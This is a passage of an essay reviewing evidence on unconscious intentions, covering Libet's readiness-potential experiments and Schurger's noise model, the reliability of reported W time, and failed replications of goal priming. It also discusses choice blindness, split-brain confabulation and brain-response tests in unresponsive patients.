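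Without the noise, the level would rise to *I/k*, where the input and the leak balance, and stay there. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) gives the values Schurger used. With *I* at 0.11 and *k* at 0.5, the level would settle at 0.22, below the threshold of 0.298, so the input alone would never produce a movement. The noise, with *c* at 0.1, typically moves the level about 0.1 above or below that balance. Eventually it pushes the level over the threshold, and the person moves.

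Nothing that happens half a second before the level crosses the threshold makes the crossing inevitable. The level may have come just as close several times and fallen back. But when many runs of the model are aligned at the moment they cross the threshold, their average level rises smoothly up to that moment.

In a simpler case, a gambler bets a pound on each toss of a fair coin and goes home as soon as she is ten pounds ahead. During any one evening her winnings go up and down. But if we line up a hundred evenings by the moment she leaves and average her winnings at each earlier toss, they appear to climb steadily towards ten pounds. They appear to climb because we selected the tosses that ended with her ten pounds ahead, not because anything happened to the coin when the climb seemed to begin.

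Schurger's simulated curve fits the readiness potential until about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the model also produces realistic waiting times. If the model is right, whatever settles that the person will move *now* happens close to the movement, perhaps no earlier than when Libet's students said they became aware of intending to move. There would then be no unconscious intention in the third of a second before that reported awareness.

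Libet and colleagues had considered a similar model in 1983. They objected that something must push the random activity towards the threshold, and that this push would have to begin when the readiness potential does, so the brain would still have started the act unconsciously. Schurger's model avoids this objection because its push is constant from the start of the trial, when the student already knew that he was going to move at some point.

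A model can fit the data even if the brain doesn't work that way. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that another model, in which the level rises in a straight line at a different speed each time, can also produce the right curve and waiting times. That model also has no late decision at the start of the rise. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential* (Schurger, 2018) replaced the original noise with a more realistic kind, in which each moment's noise resembles the noise just before it.

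He also extended the model to awareness by adding a second, slightly lower threshold. When the level crosses it, the brain gets a signal that a movement is probably about to happen, so on this account the feeling of being about to move is something like a forecast. This signal influences the W time that people report. After a long wait, the level tends to be rising slowly, so it passes the lower threshold well before the upper one. The model therefore predicts that people who wait longer before moving will report an earlier W time relative to the movement, which is what Schurger found.

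### How good is W time?

Libet's other measurement, W time, also has problems, because people report it after they have moved. Banks and Isham had people press a button without being able to feel whether it had worked, and played a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds after each press. The later the tone, the later people said they had decided to press. In another experiment, people who watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than people who saw it without the delay. The tone came after the decision, so it can't have changed when people decided. They must therefore work out W time partly from when they seem to have acted.

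Hakwan Lau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by stimulating the brain. They used a magnetic pulse to disturb the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps to prepare movements. Compared with a sham pulse, a pulse at the moment of the movement made people report W time 9 milliseconds earlier, and a pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement made them report it 16 milliseconds earlier. Both effects are tiny, but the second came from a pulse delivered after the movement had begun.

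People probably work out W time from brain activity before the movement as well as from the movement itself. Douglas and colleagues passed a weak current through the scalp over two other areas, and this moved the reported time of the intention by 60 to 70 milliseconds without changing the reported time of the movement.

None of these shifts alone is large enough to close Libet's gap. A more serious worry is that people may have had no distinct moment to report. Perhaps they flexed a wrist without clearly experiencing a decision and then, because the experimenter wanted a time, gave a plausible one just before the movement. Libet and colleagues acknowledged the opposite possibility, that people were briefly aware of the urge earlier and forgot it, but they knew of no evidence for this. Watching the clock may also distort the brain recording. Miller and colleagues found that watching the clock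 makes the readiness potential considerably larger, which might make the potential seem to begin too early.

Triggiani and colleagues conclude that researchers must discard W time as a measure of when the experience of intending begins. They think this experience may have no single starting point and may last from before the movement until after it. They also say that the start of the readiness potential doesn't mark an intention that the person is bound to carry out, and that the time of conscious intention is still unknown. Mele and Schurger are two of the review's nine authors, so it isn't independent support for either of them, but the case against W time rests mostly on other people's experiments.

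### Interrupting people before they move

Matsuhashi and Hallett avoided asking people to remember when they had become aware of an intention. They played tones and told people to move whenever they liked, as soon as they thought of moving. Anyone who was already thinking of moving when a tone sounded had to cancel the movement. If people followed the instructions, a tone that came while they were aware of the intention would stop them, unless it came too late. Matsuhashi and Hallett used the tones that had stopped people to estimate when the awareness began. Their average estimate was 1.42 seconds before the movement, and people could no longer cancel during the last 130 milliseconds.

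That is more than a second earlier than Libet's W time. Matsuhashi and Hallett suggest that people can detect an intention when something prompts them to look for it, well before they would notice it on their own. Marta's intention is like this when she is thinking about dinner. If they are right, Libet's students may just not have noticed their intentions for most of the time he thought these were unconscious. But the readiness potential in this experiment began 2.17 seconds before the movement, so some brain activity still came before any awareness that could be detected with the tones.

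Gavenas and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential is related to this kind of awareness. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they wanted to, unless a tone sounded first. If it did, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. Four students had no visible readiness potential, so the brain results come from the other 20.

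The readiness potential was about the same size before tones where people answered "yes" as before tones where they answered "no". It should have been larger before the "yes" tones if it reflects an intention that people can detect. The results were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one (a Bayes factor of 0.091). A readiness potential did appear before tones that came too late for people to stop. When the researchers mixed these trials with the "yes" trials, the readiness potential seemed to be linked to awareness, which may be why an earlier experiment by Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had found a link.

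The students' answers weren't random, because they said "yes" more often the longer they had waited. The "yes" answers also went with a change in brain rhythms over the motor cortex just before the tone. But in the simulations that best matched the readiness potential, the answer depended on whether the activity kept rising in the fifth of a second *after* the tone. If people do answer partly on the basis of brain activity after the tone, that would be a problem for Matsuhashi and Hallett, because the tone they used to detect awareness may help to produce it. Schurger is also an author of this study, so someone else ought to repeat it.

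Schneider and colleagues interrupted people in a different way. They trained a computer to predict from a person's brain activity when she was about to move, and had it turn on a light when it predicted a movement. They then asked her what she had been thinking. In about 30 per cent of cases, people said they hadn't been thinking about moving. The computer gave false alarms about 15 per cent of the time, and Triggiani and colleagues treat the remaining 15 per cent as cases in which the brain had formed an intention and the person was unaware of it. This is the most direct evidence for unconscious proximal intentions in their review. But even if all these people would have moved a moment later, they may not have settled on moving yet, because the computer could have been detecting brain activity that comes before an intention.

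### Electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of awake patients to find out which areas they must avoid damaging. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that when they passed a current into the supplementary motor area of patients with epilepsy, some felt an "urge" to move or felt that a movement was about to happen. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, during surgery. Stimulating the right side gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left side made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had made the movement, although their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths and limbs but denied having moved.

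So the brain can produce the feeling of intending without the movement, or the movement without the feeling. Neither case is an example of an unconscious intention. The patients who wanted to talk were conscious of wanting to. The patients whose limbs moved were receiving a current in their premotor cortex, and nothing suggests that the movements served any aim of theirs. The studies also don't show when the feeling normally occurs.

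Recordings from single neurons are more informative about timing, and they don't have to be averaged to show a clear signal, as the readiness potential does. In 2011, Fried and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients performing Libet's task and could predict individual movements. From the activity of a group of neurons in the supplementary motor area half a second before the reported W time, they could predict that a patient was about to decide to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy, much better than the scanner's prediction of left or right. Schurger could still say that the activity happened to be high, and that high activity makes a movement likely without being an intention.

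In a trial of implants that record from the parietal cortex, a paralysed woman played a virtual piano by attempting finger movements, which a computer turned into key presses. Sometimes, she said, "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to explain what the computer was detecting.

Two people with paralysed limbs took part in the first experiment. A cue showed them whether to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand. They chose when to do it and used Libet's clock to report when they felt the urge. As in earlier studies, brain activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the urge. Its timing was tied more closely to the movement than to the reported urge, so it probably has more to do with producing movements than with being aware of them. The researchers traced the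 start of the activity back to the moment the cue appeared.

In a second experiment, one of the two participants could decide before each cue whether to take part in that trial, and she took part in about 65 per cent of 286 trials. In those trials the cue set off the usual activity. In the others the activity either didn't appear or quickly died away. Aflalo and colleagues infer that the person has already consciously decided to do the trial and knows which movement to make, and that the early activity is the parietal cortex preparing that movement. This activity resembles the constant input in Schurger's model, which also comes from having agreed to the task.

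Their last experiment is harder to explain this way. The same participant chose freely among three movements, and the researchers asked her to make each one as soon as she had decided on it. They could predict her next movement at about the time she was making the current one, often nearly two seconds in advance. If she followed the instruction, her brain was preparing a particular movement well before she decided to make it. However, she didn't report when she decided, and having to avoid repeating the same sequences would have encouraged her to think ahead.

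In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) recorded from the primary motor cortex, the last part of the cortex to become involved before a movement. Their only participant was a man whose spinal injury had cut the connection between his brain and his hand. When a computer detected from his motor cortex that he was trying to close the hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles so that the hand squeezed a ball. On average, he felt the intention 71 milliseconds before the movement. On trials where the researchers prevented the movement, the neurons began to fire 14 milliseconds after the time he reported for the intention, give or take about 120 milliseconds. In this area, the activity and the experience seem to begin together.

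His reports make this less certain. He placed his movements and the tones about half a second before they happened. If he also placed his intentions half a second too early, the neurons had been firing for about that long before he felt the intention. He reported the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when the researchers prevented his hand from moving than when they let it move. This is further evidence that people work out the time of an intention partly from what follows it. Even if the motor cortex does become active just as people feel the intention, the parietal and supplementary motor areas have already been active for some time.

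### Does the conscious intention do anything?

Daniel Wegner goes further and concludes from such research that conscious intentions don't cause actions. In his view, unconscious processes in the brain produce both the action and the thought of doing it. The person is aware only of the thought and then the action. Because the thought comes just before the action and matches it, she infers that the thought caused the action, just as people who see one ball reach another infer that the first made the second move.

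People can be wrong about whether they decided to do something. Kühn and Brass had participants press buttons as quickly as they could when a picture appeared. Occasionally the picture changed colour, which meant they could choose whether to press. Afterwards they said whether they had had time to choose. Many of the presses they said they had chosen were as fast as presses that involved no choice, so the participants had probably started moving too early to stop. But people can sometimes feel responsible for a decision they didn't make and still usually be right about whether they decided.

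Haggard and Libet argue that if the conscious intention comes after the readiness potential begins, it must be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it". But it could be both a consequence of earlier brain activity and a cause of later activity, just as a domino knocked over by one domino can knock over the next. Libet himself thought that people become aware of the intention in time to stop the movement. If so, it is hard to see why the conscious intention couldn't also help to cause the movement.

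Mele's main reply to Wegner is that nobody has shown that the intention exists as early as the readiness potential. He compares Libet's task with one in which people move at a signal. They usually move within about a quarter of a second of the signal, and presumably they don't form the intention to move *now* until they detect it. If an intention takes so little time to produce a movement, one that formed 550 milliseconds before the movement would be strangely slow. The intention more likely forms about 200 milliseconds before, close to W time. Wegner could answer that someone waiting for a signal has already prepared the movement and so needs less time.

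Mele also relies on his distinction between an intention and the awareness of it. Even if Wegner is right that the awareness comes too late to affect the movement, the intention might still have caused the movement without the person being aware of it at the time. This preserves the causal role of intentions by allowing that proximal intentions may be unconscious. Wegner can't accept this because he defines intentions as conscious, but the experiments don't support his definition over Mele's.

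Finally, even if conscious proximal intentions had no effect on action, conscious distal intentions might have a large one. Libet's students flexed their wrists because they had agreed to take part in an experiment and understood the instructions. Mele points to studies in which people who decided in advance when and where they would do something, such as a medical self-examination, were much more likely to do it than people who had only decided to do it at some point. This is difficult to explain if conscious decisions have no effect on action.

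Libet's students also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices like this with choices that people had reasons to care about. Triggiani and colleagues take the results to mean that findings about the readiness potential in arbitrary choices may not apply to choices people care about. Someone may think for months about whether to emigrate, and no experiment with a clock has timed an intention like that.

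## Do people pursue goals they are unaware of?

Libet's clock experiments concern urges that last a second or two, but Marta's walks go on for months. Social psychologists have looked for longer-lasting hidden aims. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on intentions, Schmitz and Gollwitzer describe a woman at a party where she knows nobody and will never see the guests again. She didn't come to make friends, but the music and fancy clothes are like those at earlier parties where she wanted company. On their account, these cues revive the old goal. She prefers talking to people to doing anything else, returns to it after an interruption, and stops once she has had enough, but she couldn't report having had the goal.

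The psychologist John Bargh proposed in 1990 that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. He reasoned that people store goals in memory as they store stereotypes, so if something can activate a stereotype without their noticing, it should be able to activate a goal in the same way. Gollwitzer and Bargh call such motivation "unconscious" because outside stimuli, rather than a conscious choice, trigger and guide it.

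People often know about goals that something outside them has triggered. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, gives the example of Filomena, who presses her accelerator when the traffic light turns green. The light triggers her action, but she still intends to press the pedal and presumably knows it. Evidence that a cue triggered a goal therefore shows how the goal started, not that the person was unaware of it.

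### Thirteen words in a grid

Researchers usually study this question with priming. They give people words or pictures connected with a goal, in a task supposedly unrelated to the next one. They then watch how people behave in the next task, and afterwards ask them what they thought had influenced them. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments that primed the goal of either performing well or cooperating.

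*Unconscious Motives and Actions* (Lumer, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants searched a ten-by-ten grid of letters for 13 words listed underneath. One group's list included "win", "compete", "succeed", "strive", "attain", "achieve" and "master", while the other group had neutral words. Everyone then searched three more grids, which hid ten foods, ten bugs and ten colours. Participants who had seen the achievement words found 26 of these 30 words on average, and the others found 21.5. No participant suspected that the first puzzle had affected how they did on the rest.

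The effect of the achievement words could be simple association, since people recognise the word "city" faster if they have just read "house". But an association should fade, whereas Bargh and colleagues held that a goal gets stronger until the person attains it. In their third experiment, some participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the first puzzle and the others. The delay more than doubled the effect.

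Bargh and colleagues also reported that people with a primed goal persist at a task and return to it after an interruption. Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman tested for flexibility with a task in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the rule from hearing "right" or "wrong" after each card, and the rule changes without warning. The researchers reported that people primed with achievement words were quicker to give up a rule that had stopped working, whereas someone acting from habit would have stuck with it.

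### The replications

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated the word-search experiment with the same words. The experimenter waited outside the room and didn't know which list each student had. Among 98 students, those with the achievement words found 17.8 words on average and the others found 19.4, a difference slightly in the opposite direction from the original result. Measured in standard deviations, the difference (*d*) was −0.24, whereas Harris and colleagues estimate that it was 0.70 in the original. They then ran the family-tree version with 66 students, and both groups found an average of 19.3 words.

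If the true effect were as large as the original one, these experiments would have had a 93 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If *d* were 0.2, each would have had less than a 20 per cent chance, and the original experiment would have been even less likely to detect an effect. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. *The automated will*, the study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempts.

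Bargh suggested that it might matter whether the experimenter stays in the room. Harris and colleagues reply that other researchers have reported goal priming over the internet, with no experimenter present. According to Scientific American, Bargh and his supporters argue that the slightest change in conditions can affect the outcome. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis said, "There are moderators that we are unaware of." He may be right, but this defence makes the effect less interesting, because if it disappears when the experimenter leaves the room, it probably doesn't explain much of what people do in everyday life.

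Chen and colleagues pooled 40 effects from 23 studies of primed achievement goals and found an average *d* of 0.45. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) added three laboratory experiments and got 0.44. Chen and colleagues found a larger average effect, 0.68, in workplaces. One of these workplace studies reported that workers in a fund-raising call centre raised nearly 30 per cent more money after seeing a photograph of a woman winning a race.

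Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, doubt this result and point out that 0.68 is twice the average effect of 0.34 that another meta-analysis found for goals people set explicitly. It would be strange if a photograph of a runner improved people's work more than giving them a target did. Chen and colleagues reported no test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not failures, which makes the published average too high. When Shanks and Vadillo analysed 13 workplace effects from 683 people, they found signs of this bias, and most of the studies were too small to be reliable. Weingarten and colleagues had already found publication bias in a much larger set of goal-priming experiments. Adding three more studies barely changed the average, but that does not reduce the concern about bias.

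Research on money priming, which exposes people to images or ideas of money, shows how serious the bias can be. Shanks and Vadillo cite an analysis in which 62 per cent of ordinary studies had positive results, compared with only 11 per cent of studies with methods and predictions registered in advance.

The statistical argument isn't over. *Priming Behavior* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) pooled 351 studies of many kinds of prime and found an average *d* of 0.37, which held up after adjustment for publication bias. Some primes may well have a modest effect on some behaviour. But that average includes many primes unrelated to goals, and it doesn't show that the word-search result is reliable.

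The evidence for a related effect has weakened. In August 2026, Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* re-examined Bargh's claim that students walk more slowly after reading words about old age. Bargh and his colleagues reported effect sizes of 1.04 and 0.79 in 1996, from two studies of 30 people each. The best-known failure to replicate this came in 2012, but Dijksterhuis and colleagues had already made the same comparison in 1998 and found effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant.

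### Unaware of what?

Suppose the original results were sound after all. A student who circles "succeed" and then finds more bugs than her neighbour might be unaware of the word, its influence on her, the goal of doing well, or the fact that she is pursuing that goal.

She must have been aware of the word, because she found and circled it. (In some other experiments, the words flash up too briefly for anyone to read.) The questions at the end of the session were about the word's influence. Harris and colleagues asked their students what they thought the experiment was about, whether one task might have affected another, and how the first puzzle could have been related to the later ones. Only four of the 178 students worked out the connection. The researchers didn't ask whether the students wanted to do well or were trying to. If asked, she would probably have said yes to both, since the experimenter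 had just told her to find as many words as she could.

Being unaware of a goal is also different from being unaware that one is pursuing it. The woman at the party may know that she would like some company but not realise that this is why she is still standing by the buffet at midnight. The word-search experiments did not test for either kind of unawareness.

Schmitz and Gollwitzer say that their partygoer couldn't report her goal, but they make a weaker claim about the participants in actual experiments. They say that these people know they are doing something, and often know about the prime, but don't know that a primed goal has affected their behaviour. This is a much smaller gap in self-knowledge. A man who smells fresh bread and decides to buy a loaf may not realise that the smell prompted him, but he knows he is going to the baker's.

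The most promising cases involve a primed goal that leads people to break a social norm. Someone primed with winning might be rude to a stranger, and then feel irritated because she can't explain why she was rude. Schmitz and Gollwitzer call this an "explanatory vacuum". She seems to lack a reason she can recognise, but she might still know that she had been trying to win, and be puzzled only about why winning had mattered so much.

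The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that the usual questions show that people were unaware of the influence. In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, they argued that a test of awareness should cover whatever guided the behaviour, come as soon as possible afterwards, and give people the best chance of remembering. A few general questions at the end of a session do badly on all these points. People may have forgotten a passing thought or may not think it worth mentioning, and the questions may be about the wrong thing. A student might finish the first puzzle, think "right, I'm going to be good at this", and set to work on the next. If she is then asked whether the first puzzle affected her performance and says no, the researcher counts her as unaware, even though her goal was conscious.

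Better questions would help, but the question itself may create the awareness, as it may when someone is asked whether she knew she was pacing. This is a reason to treat "no awareness detected" as a weak result, not as evidence that everyone was aware.

### If the bus stops, I'll ring her

Peter Gollwitzer, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, is also known for research on deliberate plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which he calls implementation intentions. "I'll ring my mother this week" is an ordinary intention, while "When I get off the bus tonight, I'll ring my mother" is an implementation intention because it ties the action to a cue.

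The studies of medical self-examination that Mele uses against Wegner are of this kind. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* reports that all the women who wrote down when and where they would examine their breasts in the next month did so, compared with 53 per cent of those who didn't write this down. In another experiment, people who had recently recovered from drug addiction had to write a CV. Of those who planned when and where they would write it that day, 80 per cent finished it. The others planned when and where they would have lunch, and none wrote a CV.

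People form these plans consciously, but they seem to carry them out automatically. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reviews experiments in which such plans helped people overcome responses that are normally hard to control by trying, including stereotypes, unwanted snacking and the effects of primed goals. The argument is that a plan must be automatic to take effect before another automatic process does. This argument isn't conclusive, because a plan might also work by making people more watchful, but it fits many people's experience of dialling before they have thought about it.

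With either an implementation intention or a primed goal, a cue would start the behaviour without a fresh decision. They differ in how the cue came to have this effect. The woman with the phone linked the bus stop to the call on purpose, and if a friend asked what she was doing, she would say that she had been meaning to ring her mother. Her intention isn't unconscious just because the call starts automatically, any more than the driver's intention to turn into her street is unconscious because her hand goes to the indicator automatically. So when a prime starts a behaviour without a decision, that alone is not evidence that the person has an intention she doesn't know about.

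### Influence or intention?

Lumer, a philosopher, thinks that if priming works at all, it mostly works through conscious decisions. In his explanations of the word-search result, the student knows what task she is doing. The achievement words may put her in an energetic mood, so that only the more effective ways of searching occur to her. Or they may make her want to do well, or lead her to consciously set herself that goal. In other experiments, a prime may just make one option more noticeable, and the person then chooses it for some other reason. In all these cases, the prime affects what comes to mind during the decision without the person noticing its effect. These explanations don't require an unconscious intention as well.

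Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?*, questions unconscious goals on different grounds. He describes the control of action as a set of nested levels, with conscious goals at the higher ones. If control works this way, a prime might change how someone searches a grid without giving her a second goal that operates independently of her conscious one.

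Flexibility is one of the features that distinguish an intention from a habit, so the card-sorting result looks harder to dismiss. But people in that experiment were consciously trying to sort the cards correctly, which includes giving up an old rule quickly, so their flexibility could have come entirely from that conscious goal. A conscious wish to do well could also build up over five minutes, which could explain the growing effect after the family tree.

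A better experiment would set the primed goal against the conscious one. Suppose researchers prime a woman to cooperate and then tell her to beat her opponent at a game. She believes she is trying to win, but she keeps making moves that help him. When the researchers block those moves, she finds others that help him just as much. They question her carefully straight afterwards, and she sincerely denies having wanted to help. Her goal of helping him would be a serious candidate for an unconscious intention, and her behaviour would be much better evidence than finding a few extra words in a puzzle.

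Even then, persistence and flexibility would not be enough to show an intention. Schmitz and Gollwitzer trace these criteria to behaviourists, who used "goal" as a label for a pattern of behaviour, and to philosophers who also applied them to machines. A missile that corrects its course meets the criteria. Schmitz and Gollwitzer accept the label for some animal and machine behaviour, but call it "highly misleading" as an account of human intention in general. An intention also has to fit with a person's other plans, and during an experiment that takes up part of an afternoon, she has no other plans to adjust. Nobody in these studies gave up a lift home or an evening class to pursue a primed goal, as Marta might.

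Even if goal priming replicated, it would show at most that people's surroundings can change how hard they try, or what they try first, without their noticing. That is an automatic influence on action, and often on an intention they already have. The partygoer would be a stronger case if she really was seeking company and couldn't have said so, but she is an illustration, not a participant in an experiment.

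## How reliable are people's reports of their own intentions?

Psychologists often conclude that a goal was unconscious because people didn't mention it afterwards. Libet also relied on what people told him when he measured W time. Much of the evidence about unconscious intentions therefore depends on how accurate people's reports are. Someone can report an intention she didn't have, or fail to report one she did. Marta may be doing both when she says she walks past Ines's house for the exercise.

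### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers had been trying to influence people with smells, which didn't work, and found the effect of position by accident.)

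They also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to work out how to get hold of two hanging cords at once. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and set one of the cords swinging, as if by chance. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some participants had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which doesn't help solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't.

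Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel, with or without two descriptive passages. The passages had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but most students who had read the passages thought there was an effect. Students who hadn't read them predicted almost the same effects. When the real cause is obvious, people's reports are accurate, but on this theory they are accurate for the same reason that a bystander's would be. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly give that as the reason.

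Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The critics also reanalysed a related study and found evidence that its participants knew something about what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might be able to observe herself comparing two pairs of stockings and choosing one, but not that their position had swayed her.

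The stocking result also can't show that any particular shopper was wrong to deny that position had influenced them. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so some of the denials were probably correct.

Even if all the shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, none of them was trying to choose by position. Each meant to pick the best pair, and would have said so. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people generally know more about their own plans than observers do, and that someone may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. So their results are consistent with people often being wrong about why they made a choice but usually right about what they meant to do.

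### The switched photograph

A later experiment came closer to testing intentions and could show when an individual person was mistaken. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

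People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of the 354 switched trials (13 per cent). Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These are confabulations, false accounts that people give without realising they have made them up. Others described the face they had really chosen, saying for example that they had picked a woman for her smile while holding a picture of a solemn one.

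Later studies have also found this effect, which the researchers call choice blindness. The same team repeated the experiment with similar results in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. In a Lund University thesis, Gabriel Vogel reports that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it.

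A participant who says "I chose her because of her dark hair" is wrong about which face she chose, as well as about why. This is closer to reporting an intention she didn't have than anything in the stocking study. But she makes the error after the choice is over and after someone has handed her misleading evidence. If the experimenter had asked "Which one are you going for?" as her finger moved, she would presumably have given the right answer. She also had no reason to remember the face, because nothing depended on it, whereas most people would notice if an estate agent gave them the keys to the wrong house.

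In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake. People very confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. Perhaps they had a better memory of where they had meant to move than of which face they had meant to choose. If so, people remember only some parts of an intention and use those to work out the rest.

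In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 people to test whether better questions would help. For two of the three switched pairs, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For the third, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the person for 17 to 45 minutes. The experimenter asked them to recall the moment of seeing the two faces, then describe what they had looked at, in what order, and how they had known that they had decided. The experimenter never asked "why" in this interview, because that invites people to justify themselves.

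People detected 20 of 25 switches (80 per cent) after the long interview and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without it. These totals include people who identified the switched picture only after the researchers had explained the trick. People noticed the switch at once in 8 of the 25 trials with the interview and 5 of the 48 without it.

People can remember more about a choice than their quick answers suggest. But anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face is more likely to notice when it is swapped for another, even if she has learned nothing about how she decided. Noticing the swap therefore confirms that she remembers the face, but not that her account of why she chose it is correct. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer suggested nothing about the faces and that the transcripts can confirm this, but someone should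 repeat the study with an interviewer who doesn't know.

### Going to get a Coke

The most striking reports of invented intentions come from split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. The right half controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left side of the visual field (Gazzaniga, 1998). An experimenter can therefore flash a written command on the left side and expect it to reach only the half that usually can't speak.

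*A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who could read with his right hemisphere. When the command was "stand up", he stood. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar case with the command "walk". The patient gets up and explains, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke."

Needing to stretch is a cause, or perhaps a motive, but getting a Coke is an aim. It seems clear that this aim didn't get him out of his chair. Even so, he may have been telling the truth about what he intended by the time he spoke. He found himself walking, someone asked where he was going, and a Coke may have seemed like a good idea. If he went on to the fridge and drank one, he had probably decided to get it while answering, in which case he was wrong only about why he stood up. It would help to know whether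 he would have sat down again if someone had handed him a Coke on the way.

It is also unclear whose intention he was wrong about. Many writers have thought that a split brain contains two conscious subjects. If so, the one who speaks is misdescribing what the other is doing, which isn't a failure to know one's own mind. If there is only one subject, he has followed an instruction and can't say so, and his case looks much more like Marta's.

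de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, conclude that the evidence isn't yet good enough to decide between these views. They also think the usual textbook story is too simple. In that story, a patient says he saw nothing on the left while his left hand correctly draws what was there. But patients can accurately say that something appeared on the left, and where. In some experiments their performance depends mainly on which side the picture is on, and hardly at all on whether they answer with the left hand, the right hand or in words. So perception seems to be largely divided, while the control of action is largely unified, at least under some conditions.

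In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) gave patients tasks such as naming an object held in the left hand. Three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum showed the expected disconnection. A fourth, who had about one centimetre of it left, showed none on any task, although the researchers had expected him to combine only visual information. The study confirms that the division behind the famous anecdotes is real when the cut is complete. It does not show how often such patients invent an aim, because none of the tasks asked them to explain an action that a hidden command had prompted.

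### Unable to answer

Some people with severe brain injuries don't move when a doctor asks them to squeeze a hand. Bedside tests can't distinguish someone who doesn't understand from someone who understands, tries and can't move. Researchers therefore ask these patients to imagine doing something and look for a response in the brain.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this kind, reports on 353 adults at six centres. Of these, 241 did not respond to commands at the bedside. Some were in a coma or a vegetative state, and others showed limited signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The researchers gave them instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. Sixty of the 241,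 or 25 per cent, responded to the instructions in their brain activity. Most earlier studies were smaller and found between 10 and 20 per cent.

Such a response is hard to explain unless the patient meant to do as the researchers asked. These patients had to remember an instruction and keep returning to the task for several minutes. Neither a reflex nor merely understanding the word "tennis" would produce that, though hearing the word might briefly call up an image of tennis in anyone who understands it.

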